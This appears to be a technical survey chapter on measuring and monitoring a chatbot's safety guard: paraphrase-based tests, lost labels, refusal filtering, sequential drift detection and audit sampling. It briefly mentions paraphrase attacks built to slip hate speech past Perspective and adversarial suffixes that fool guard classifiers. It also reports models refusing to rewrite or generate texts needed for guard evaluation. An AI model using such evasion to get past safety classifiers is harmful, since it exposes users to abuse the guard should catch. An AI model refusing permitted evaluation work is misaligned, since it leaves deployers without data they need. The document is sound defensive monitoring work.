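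Becker and colleagues checked ten paraphrases of hateful texts by hand. Four were no longer hateful, and five no longer targeted the same group. With so few texts, the true share that stopped being hateful could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The paraphrases also came from an attack designed to get hate speech past Perspective. Such an attack would favour versions that had become harmless, so ordinary rewriting may preserve the hate more often.

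*Know Thy Judge* shows that labels can remain correct after a text is restyled. Human annotators labelled its restyled chatbot responses without seeing the old labels, and agreed with those labels on 99% to 100% of the texts, depending on the style. However, the sample had only 100 responses, and the originals were already machine-written.

A language model is a poor substitute for such a human check. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used one small model to write responses, paraphrase them and judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. On a benchmark with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that this judge accepted met their standard for equivalence. (Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this figure.)

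In one of their examples, rewriting "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard's estimate that the text was safe from 21% to 90%. The higher estimate was arguably correct, because the original could be a demand to close a country's borders, while the rewrite sounds like advice about a server room.

### Refusals

Sometimes the model refuses to rewrite a comment. If the deployer leaves "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in the test set under the label "harmful", the guard will correctly pass it and the test will count this as a miss. Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts and found in a manual check that about 14% to 20% of the results were refusals. A filter flagged only 9.4% of the paraphrases as refusals, so it may have missed a third to a half of them. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise refusals, which may work better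 than a list of stock phrases.

Refusal rates vary widely, even for one model. GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 (0.3%) of Ferrara and colleagues' 70,041 requests. But when Yuan and colleagues asked it to remove the hate from 11,905 hateful posts, it initially refused 4,103 (34%). A second prompt recovered 474 of the refused posts.

Models probably refuse most often on the most extreme comments, so the pairs left after removing refusals provide little evidence of how the guard handles the worst texts. The deployer can at least compare the guard's FNR on the removed originals with its FNR on those that remain.

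### How lost labels inflate the FNR

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the harmful comments become harmless in rewriting but keep their old label. If the guard treats them like any other harmless text, the measured FNR is

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{measured}}=(1-\lambda)\,\text{FNR}_{\text{true}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

The table applies this to the example, with an FPR of 1.9%.

| Harmful posts that lost their harm | Measured FNR if the true FNR is 4% | True FNR if the measured FNR is 30% |
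|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 26.4% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 22.4% |
| 20% | 22.8% | 13.0% |
| 28% | 30.3% | 3.5% |

If rewriting made about 28% of Zhang and Ren's harmful posts harmless, their detector would be as good on machine text as on human text. There is no evidence that it made that many harmless, but their similarity check can't rule it out.

Labels that no longer fit the rewritten text distort the FPR much less than the FNR, because rewriting seldom makes a harmless text harmful. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, 87.1% of polite sentences stayed polite. Zhang and Ren's results are therefore hard to interpret, since a large rise in the FNR with almost no change in the FPR could mean that the detector fails on machine wording or that the paraphraser removed the harm.

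Pinneri and Louizos's results have the same ambiguity. For each of six guards, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently called safe had a paraphrase that was called unsafe.

A small amount of human labelling can settle the question. In the example, the guard passed 600 rewrites with the label "harmful". Suppose people read a random 100 of these and find that 30 are no longer harmful. About 180 of the 600 apparent misses are then false, and the FNR is 420 out of 1,820, or 23%. Allowing for the size of the sample, it lies between about 21% and 25%. (This ignores any flagged rewrites that have also become harmless.)

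The raters should also see some of the originals, because labels based only on the forum, like Zhang and Ren's, may have been wrong from the start. The raters should not know which texts are rewrites.

### Style and domain

Zhang and Ren had two hypotheses about why their detector did badly in production. One was that language models write in a different style from people. The other was that the domain had changed, because people use language models for far more than the subjects covered by the training posts. Rewriting tests only the first hypothesis, because a rewritten forum post is still a forum post about loneliness or exams, whereas a deployed model also writes answers, code and advice.

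Domain probably mattered a lot for their detector, whose FNR was much higher on the production logs than on the paraphrased posts, though the two sets also differ in other ways. A further experiment also suggests this. Zhang and Ren trained another detector with the same kind of human-written self-harm posts, but replaced the teenagers' posts with false alarms from the logs. It missed only 4 of the 89 harmful log texts, even though people had written all the self-harm posts it was trained on. They give no results for this detector on the paraphrased posts, so it isn't clear whether the change also made it better at handling machine style.

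A result from comments can fail to carry over to a chatbot. In Yue and Vance's work, Haiku flagged too much text containing "you" in comments from news sites, Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Chatbots often address their users as "you", so a deployer who had tested only comments might have wrongly expected many false alarms on the chatbot's messages.

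The deployer can partly correct the FPR for the difference in topics by weighting the FPR on each topic by that topic's share of the chatbot's output. Nearly all of that output is harmless, so its mix of topics is close to the mix among harmless texts. If the guard's FPR on rewritten comments is 4% for politics and 1% for medicine, and the chatbot writes one text about politics for every nine about medicine, the weighted FPR is 1.3%. The correction doesn't cover topics that the commenters never discussed, such as code.

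The same correction doesn't work for the FNR, because nobody knows which topics the harmful outputs are about. The FNR from this test is the share of harmful texts the guard would miss if the chatbot produced the same kinds of harm as the old commenters. A well-filtered chatbot produces different kinds because of the selection effect, so the guard's true FNR on its output could be much higher.

### Generating text with a known label

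To cover new subjects and formats, the deployer can have a model write harmful and harmless texts from scratch and label each one by what the prompt asked for. Researchers have long built datasets from machine-written text, such as ToxiGen, a large 2022 collection of implicit hate speech. This method could produce harmful medical advice or insults hidden in code comments, which no collection of old comments contains.

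But a model doesn't always write what the prompt asks for. Becker and colleagues' new dataset included 2,754 prompts that requested toxic, harmful or negative text without using a jailbreak. Their labelling model classed only 734 of the responses to all non-jailbreak prompts as hateful, so at most 27% of those requests succeeded. Labelling the responses to those requests by their prompts would have been wrong most of the time. Jailbreak prompts produced far more hate speech, but they also produced harmless texts that contained swearing, which could raise the measured FPR.

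The deployed model may also write no harmful text, as happened with GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS in that study. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports similar reluctance from GPT-4 and Llama 3. The deployer would then need a less restricted model, such as Mistral-Instruct, whose style may differ from the chatbot's.

Texts that a model writes on request can also be too easy for the guard, because models use a narrower range of insults than people do. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, systems trained on such texts to clean up toxic language did worse than one trained on human examples. A guard that recognises only a few common swear words could have a very low FNR on these texts and still miss a lot of real abuse.

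The method is also circular when the generator, labeller and guard treat similar content as harmful, as Becker and colleagues suspected of their OpenAI labeller and OpenAI's moderation model. Using models from different companies and having people check a sample of the labels should reduce this problem. Neither step would add a coded insult that the generator had never learned, so the guard could miss every use of it in real traffic without changing the measured FNR.

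## Monitoring a live stream and deciding when to buy labels

A test on rewritten comments measures the guard once, but a chatbot's developer can change the model at any time. To notice such changes, a deployer has to keep testing as new texts arrive, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 79% after a month and almost 100% after a year.

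In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulations to test a standard lower limit on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But when they recalculated it as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

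The Bonferroni correction doesn't work well here because an open-ended stream has no fixed number of tests to divide by. One alternative that has been tried gives each test a smaller share of the error budget than the one before. With a total budget of 5%, the 30th daily test would need a p-value below about 0.00003. Such corrections also don't account for the overlap between tests that reuse earlier data, so they are stricter than necessary.

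### Thresholds from quiet streams

A deployer can instead find out by simulation how high the test statistic gets when nothing has changed:

1. Build many streams from texts collected before any change.
2. Run the whole monitor on each stream and record the highest value the statistic reaches.
3. Set the alarm threshold at a value that only a few of these streams exceed, for example 3%.

Leong used this method for a monitor that compares a guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The simulation accounts for the overlap between windows. But Leong used only 50 quiet streams, so the threshold depended on the two or three highest values. The threshold also applies only to streams of the simulated length, which was at most 500 texts. A chatbot with 10,000 outputs a day would produce that many in 72 minutes.

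### Test martingales

The other remedy gives a guarantee for streams of any length, and one can explain it as a bet. Suppose 10% of old comments scored above 0.2. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 dollar and stakes it on the scores of new texts. Each time a text scores above 0.2, the bettor's money doubles. Each time one doesn't, the bettor loses a ninth of it. As long as 10% of texts score above 0.2, the game is fair, because the money is multiplied on average by

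$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=1$$

The bettor's money is then a test martingale, meaning that it never falls below zero and its expected value stays the same as long as the distribution of scores doesn't change. If 10 of the first 100 texts score above 0.2, the bettor has about 3 cents. If 20 do, the bettor has 85 dollars, which is strong evidence that the scores have changed.

Ville's inequality says that in a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $c$ times the starting amount is at most $1/c$. To see why, imagine that more than one bettor in 20 reached 20 dollars. They could all stop there, and bettors would leave with more than 1 dollar on average, which a fair game rules out. A deployer who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitoring lasts and however often they look. If the share of texts above 0.2 rises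 to 20%, the alarm comes after about 70 texts. (Another bettor can bet on a fall.)

The guarantee holds only if the deployer knows the 10% exactly. In Leong's simulations of a betting test, at most 0.8% of streams had false alarms when the average score before the change was known, but up to 4.5% did when it was estimated from 500 scores.

The bettor also loses money while nothing changes. After 1,000 texts without a change, so little is left that detecting a later change would take about 900 texts instead of 70. Monitors therefore start new bets regularly. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new bet with every text and raises the alarm when the total money across all bets reaches a limit. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average time until a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets this average to at least 20,000 observations in one comparison.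 For a chatbot with 10,000 outputs a day, that would guarantee an average of only two days until a false alarm.

### Four guards on simulated streams

Leong tested the KS monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller guards. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five collections:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts (some of them actually refusals)
- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
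- harmful requests placed inside long texts
- jailbreak prompts from public databases
- harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, there were 800 runs in total. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a control stream without a change. The remaining runs all had false alarms, either before the change or on the control stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 texts after the change.

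The delay depended on both the guard and the kind of change. Llama Guard's scores triggered the alarm after 94 texts in Singlish but after only 28 with the optimised suffixes. For one of the smaller guards, the alarm came after 32 and 37 texts respectively. A deployer can't assume that a monitor tuned for one guard will work as well for another.

Leong stresses that these results measure the detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a guard that recognised every harmful prompt would also have triggered the alarm. The clearest example is the long texts, which the software cut off after 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised the alarm, after 25 to 47 texts on average, depending on the guard.

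A real change may also affect only a small share of traffic. In a simulation with artificial scores, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when 20% of the texts came from the shifted collection. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, still four times the prevalence of harm in the running example, but took about 930 texts to detect the change.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also trigger the monitor. For one of the smaller guards, Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing, programming and longer conversations, and the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM gave contradictory results on this traffic, with false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another.

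Leong also tried a martingale with 50 overlapping bets. It didn't need a separate threshold for each guard, and it raised false alarms on no more than 1% of quiet streams for any guard, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. But it was much less sensitive for the larger guards. When the share of shifted texts rose gradually to 20%, it detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard's streams, and the KS monitor did in 97%.

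### Adapting to mild shifts

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to ignore mild changes in the mix of inputs and raise an alarm only for worse ones. For each new item, WATCH measures how badly the classifier's prediction fits the true label. It then calculates the share of old labelled items with a worse fit, called a conformal p-value, $p$. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so nobody can make money by betting on it. WATCH multiplies the money staked on each bet by

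$$1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5)$$

where $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. With $\epsilon=-1$, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. This bet makes money when new items keep fitting worse than old ones.

A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones and uses it to weight the old items to resemble the new mix. Under a mild covariate shift, this makes the p-values uniform again, so the main martingale does not rise. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for weighting to help. If only the main one rises, concept shift is the more likely cause.

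On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, an unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH didn't. It was also fast at detecting concept shift. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, it needed 116 to 190 items on average across three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for a test that tracks the rate of failed predictions directly. (Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a condition on how new data may depend on earlier data, which they say doesn't affect these experiments.)

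WATCH reuses the source data's full distribution of how well predictions fit their labels, and it also needs true labels on the new data. Without those labels, a deployer could run only the martingale on inputs, which would react to machine style immediately. Even with labels, the weights would collapse when the text changes from human-written to machine-written. WATCH would suit later changes better, when the old labelled items are also machine-written.

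### Alarms only for rising error

Podkopaev and Ramdas use labels to test directly whether a classifier has become less accurate:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate on old labelled data.
2. As labels for new texts arrive, update a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. This limit is valid at all times, like the martingale.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

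If the old error rate was at most 5.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower limit on the new error rate passes 10.5%. The method uses the old data only to set the benchmark, so it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm. The other distortions were visible but reduced accuracy only slightly.

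Averaging since the start makes the test slow to detect a late failure. If the error rate is 3% for the first 900 labelled texts and then jumps to 13%, the average reaches 8% only after another 900 labels. If only 1% of texts are harmful, a guard could also start to miss all of them without raising the overall error rate by more than 1 point, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. To track the FNR, a deployer could count only harmful texts, but would then have to label about 100 random texts to find each one.

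In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace new labels with a second model, trained on old data to predict where the classifier will be wrong. They choose a cut-off above which most old texts are real errors, then track the share of new texts above it. Suppose the model marks 5% of old comments as likely errors, of which 4% are real errors and 1% are wrongly marked, all as shares of the total. On machine text it marks 12%. If wrongly marked texts are still no more than 1% of the total, at least 11% of the machine texts are real errors, up from 4%. Leaving aside margins for sampling error, the monitor raises the alarm.

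This method relies far more on the source data because it assumes that wrong marks won't become more common. Unfamiliar machine style could easily cause more wrong marks and trigger a false alarm. A coded insult that the model doesn't recognise as a likely error wouldn't trigger an alarm.

Across more than 7,000 simulated shifts in tabular data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% of alarms false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also tracks errors without labels, for models that keep adjusting after deployment, but checking its main assumption requires a labelled stream. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under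 label shift* (2020) assumes label shift, under which the guard's FNR and FPR can't change.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take a middle course with a few human labels and many from a model. Their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R=\eta\,\bar e_{\text{model, unlabelled}}+\left(\bar e_{\text{human, labelled}}-\eta\,\bar e_{\text{model, labelled}}\right)$$

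Each $\bar e$ is the guard's error rate according to the model's or people's labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. If the model's labels imply a 6% error rate on the texts people haven't labelled and 7% on the texts they have, and people's own labels give 5%, then with $\eta=1$ the estimate is 6% + (5% − 7%), or 4%. The bracket removes the model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the model's labels are, provided people label a random sample and $\eta$ depends only on earlier data. The source data again supply only the benchmark error rate.

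The gain in speed was modest. In an image test with one human label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and human labels alone did so at about step 800. A label-free method raised no alarm during the test. The test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much higher than most deployers would accept.

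The quality of the labelling model mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model answering questions, the alarm came at step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a small Qwen model.

### Shifts confined to one kind of harm

An average over all texts can hide a failure on one topic. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs five kinds of monitor on comments, which track changes in wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of comments that are toxic but passed. In tests on later comments from Civil Comments and on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, the narrower monitors detected risks that the wording monitor missed.

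However, the monitor for identity attacks uses human annotations, and the one for missed harm uses true labels. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest replacing these with delayed reviews or disagreement between models. The share of all comments that are toxic but passed also differs from the false negative rate (FNR), because it rises when toxic comments become more common, even if the classifier misses the same fraction of them.

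A deployer without labels can still monitor flag rates by topic. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 outputs are about one identity group, and the number flagged among them falls from 40 to 20. Total flags drop from 274 to 254, which could easily be chance, but the drop within the topic is significant (p ≈ 0.005). It could mean less abuse or more misses, but the deployer now knows which topic to check.

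DriftGuard raises an alarm when any of seven measures passes its threshold. As with repeated tests, the deployer has to set the thresholds together so that the system as a whole rarely raises a false alarm.

### What an audit costs

Label-free alarms can help a deployer decide when to buy labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests more labels when the inputs, the classifier's uncertainty or its calibration appear to drift. The system gets labels for random items from a recent window and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is above a set level, the system stops relying on the classifier and hands decisions over until someone fixes the classifier. It therefore requires evidence that the error rate is acceptable, whereas the earlier tests start from the assumption that the classifier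 is sound and look for evidence against it.

Such a limit on overall error is far too loose when harm is rare. With 500 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit for a single check that is 5.5 percentage points above the observed error rate, and a limit valid at all times is looser still. If only 1% of texts are harmful, the deployer has to look for misses directly among the texts the guard passed.

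In the running example, the guard passes 4 of 100 harmful outputs along with 9,722 harmless ones. A random sample of 1,000 passed texts contains 0.4 harmful ones on average, or about 3 if the FNR is 30%. The chance that the sample contains no misses is 65% in the first case and 4% in the second. If people find none, there could still plausibly be up to 27 misses among the passed texts. If they also label all the flagged texts and find 96 harmful ones, the FNR could be as high as 22%.

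The deployer can find more misses by labelling suspicious texts more often, for example those with higher scores or those that a second guard flags. To keep the estimate fair, each harmful text found has to count in inverse proportion to its chance $\pi_i$ of being in the sample:

$$\widehat{\text{misses}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful text with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two misses. The table compares ways to spend 1,000 labels when there are really 30 misses among 9,752 passed texts. The second guard is assumed to flag 1.8% of the harmless ones.

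| How the deployer spends 1,000 labels | Where the 30 misses are | Average number found | Typical error in estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Anywhere | 3 | 16 |
| Half on the 1,000 highest scores, half on the rest | 24 among the highest scores | 12 | 11 |
| Same | 15 among the highest scores | 8 | 16 |
| Same | 3 among the highest scores | 3 | 21 |
| All texts the second guard flags, then at random | 21 flagged by the second guard | 22 | 10 |
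| Same | 3 flagged by the second guard | 5 | 17 |

Finding more misses doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In the third row, people find nearly three times as many misses as in a random sample, but the typical error is the same because each miss among the low scores counts as 17.5 misses. If the guard gives most of its misses very low scores, sampling by score is worse than sampling at random. Sampling with a second guard is no better than sampling at random if that guard misses mostly the same texts.

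Every day, Pinterest samples content with unequal probabilities to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that choosing items by both risk score and number of views yields 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as choosing by views alone. In their simulation, this made confidence intervals 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power, which makes sampling rely on it more heavily, made the intervals 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed right on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

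A language model does most of Pinterest's labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human labelling. If such a labeller wrongly called just one in 1,000 harmless texts harmful, it would add about 10 false misses to the 4 real ones in the running example, raising the apparent FNR to about 12%. People can correct this by checking every passed text that the model calls harmful, which takes few human labels.

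Prediction-powered inference, the method behind Zhang and colleagues' formula, can also combine a small human audit with model labels or scores for every passed text. Suppose a model labels all 9,752 passed texts and people label a random 1,000 of them. The model calls $J$ texts harmful in total and $j$ of the 1,000, and people call $h$ of the 1,000 harmful. The estimated number of misses is

$$\widehat{\text{misses}}=\eta J+9.752\,(h-\eta j)$$

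If the model catches 24 of the 30 misses but also calls 0.5% of the harmless texts harmful, then $J$ is about 73. Relying fully on the model ($\eta=1$) raises the typical error from 16 to 22, because its false positives outnumber the real misses. The best value of $\eta$ is about 0.33, which lowers the error only to 14. With $j=8$ and $h=3$, the estimate is then 28 misses. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the harmless texts, the typical error would fall to about 9, roughly the same as with 3,000 random human labels and no model. If the model missed the same harmful texts as the guard, the estimate would still be right on average, but no more precise than with the human labels alone.
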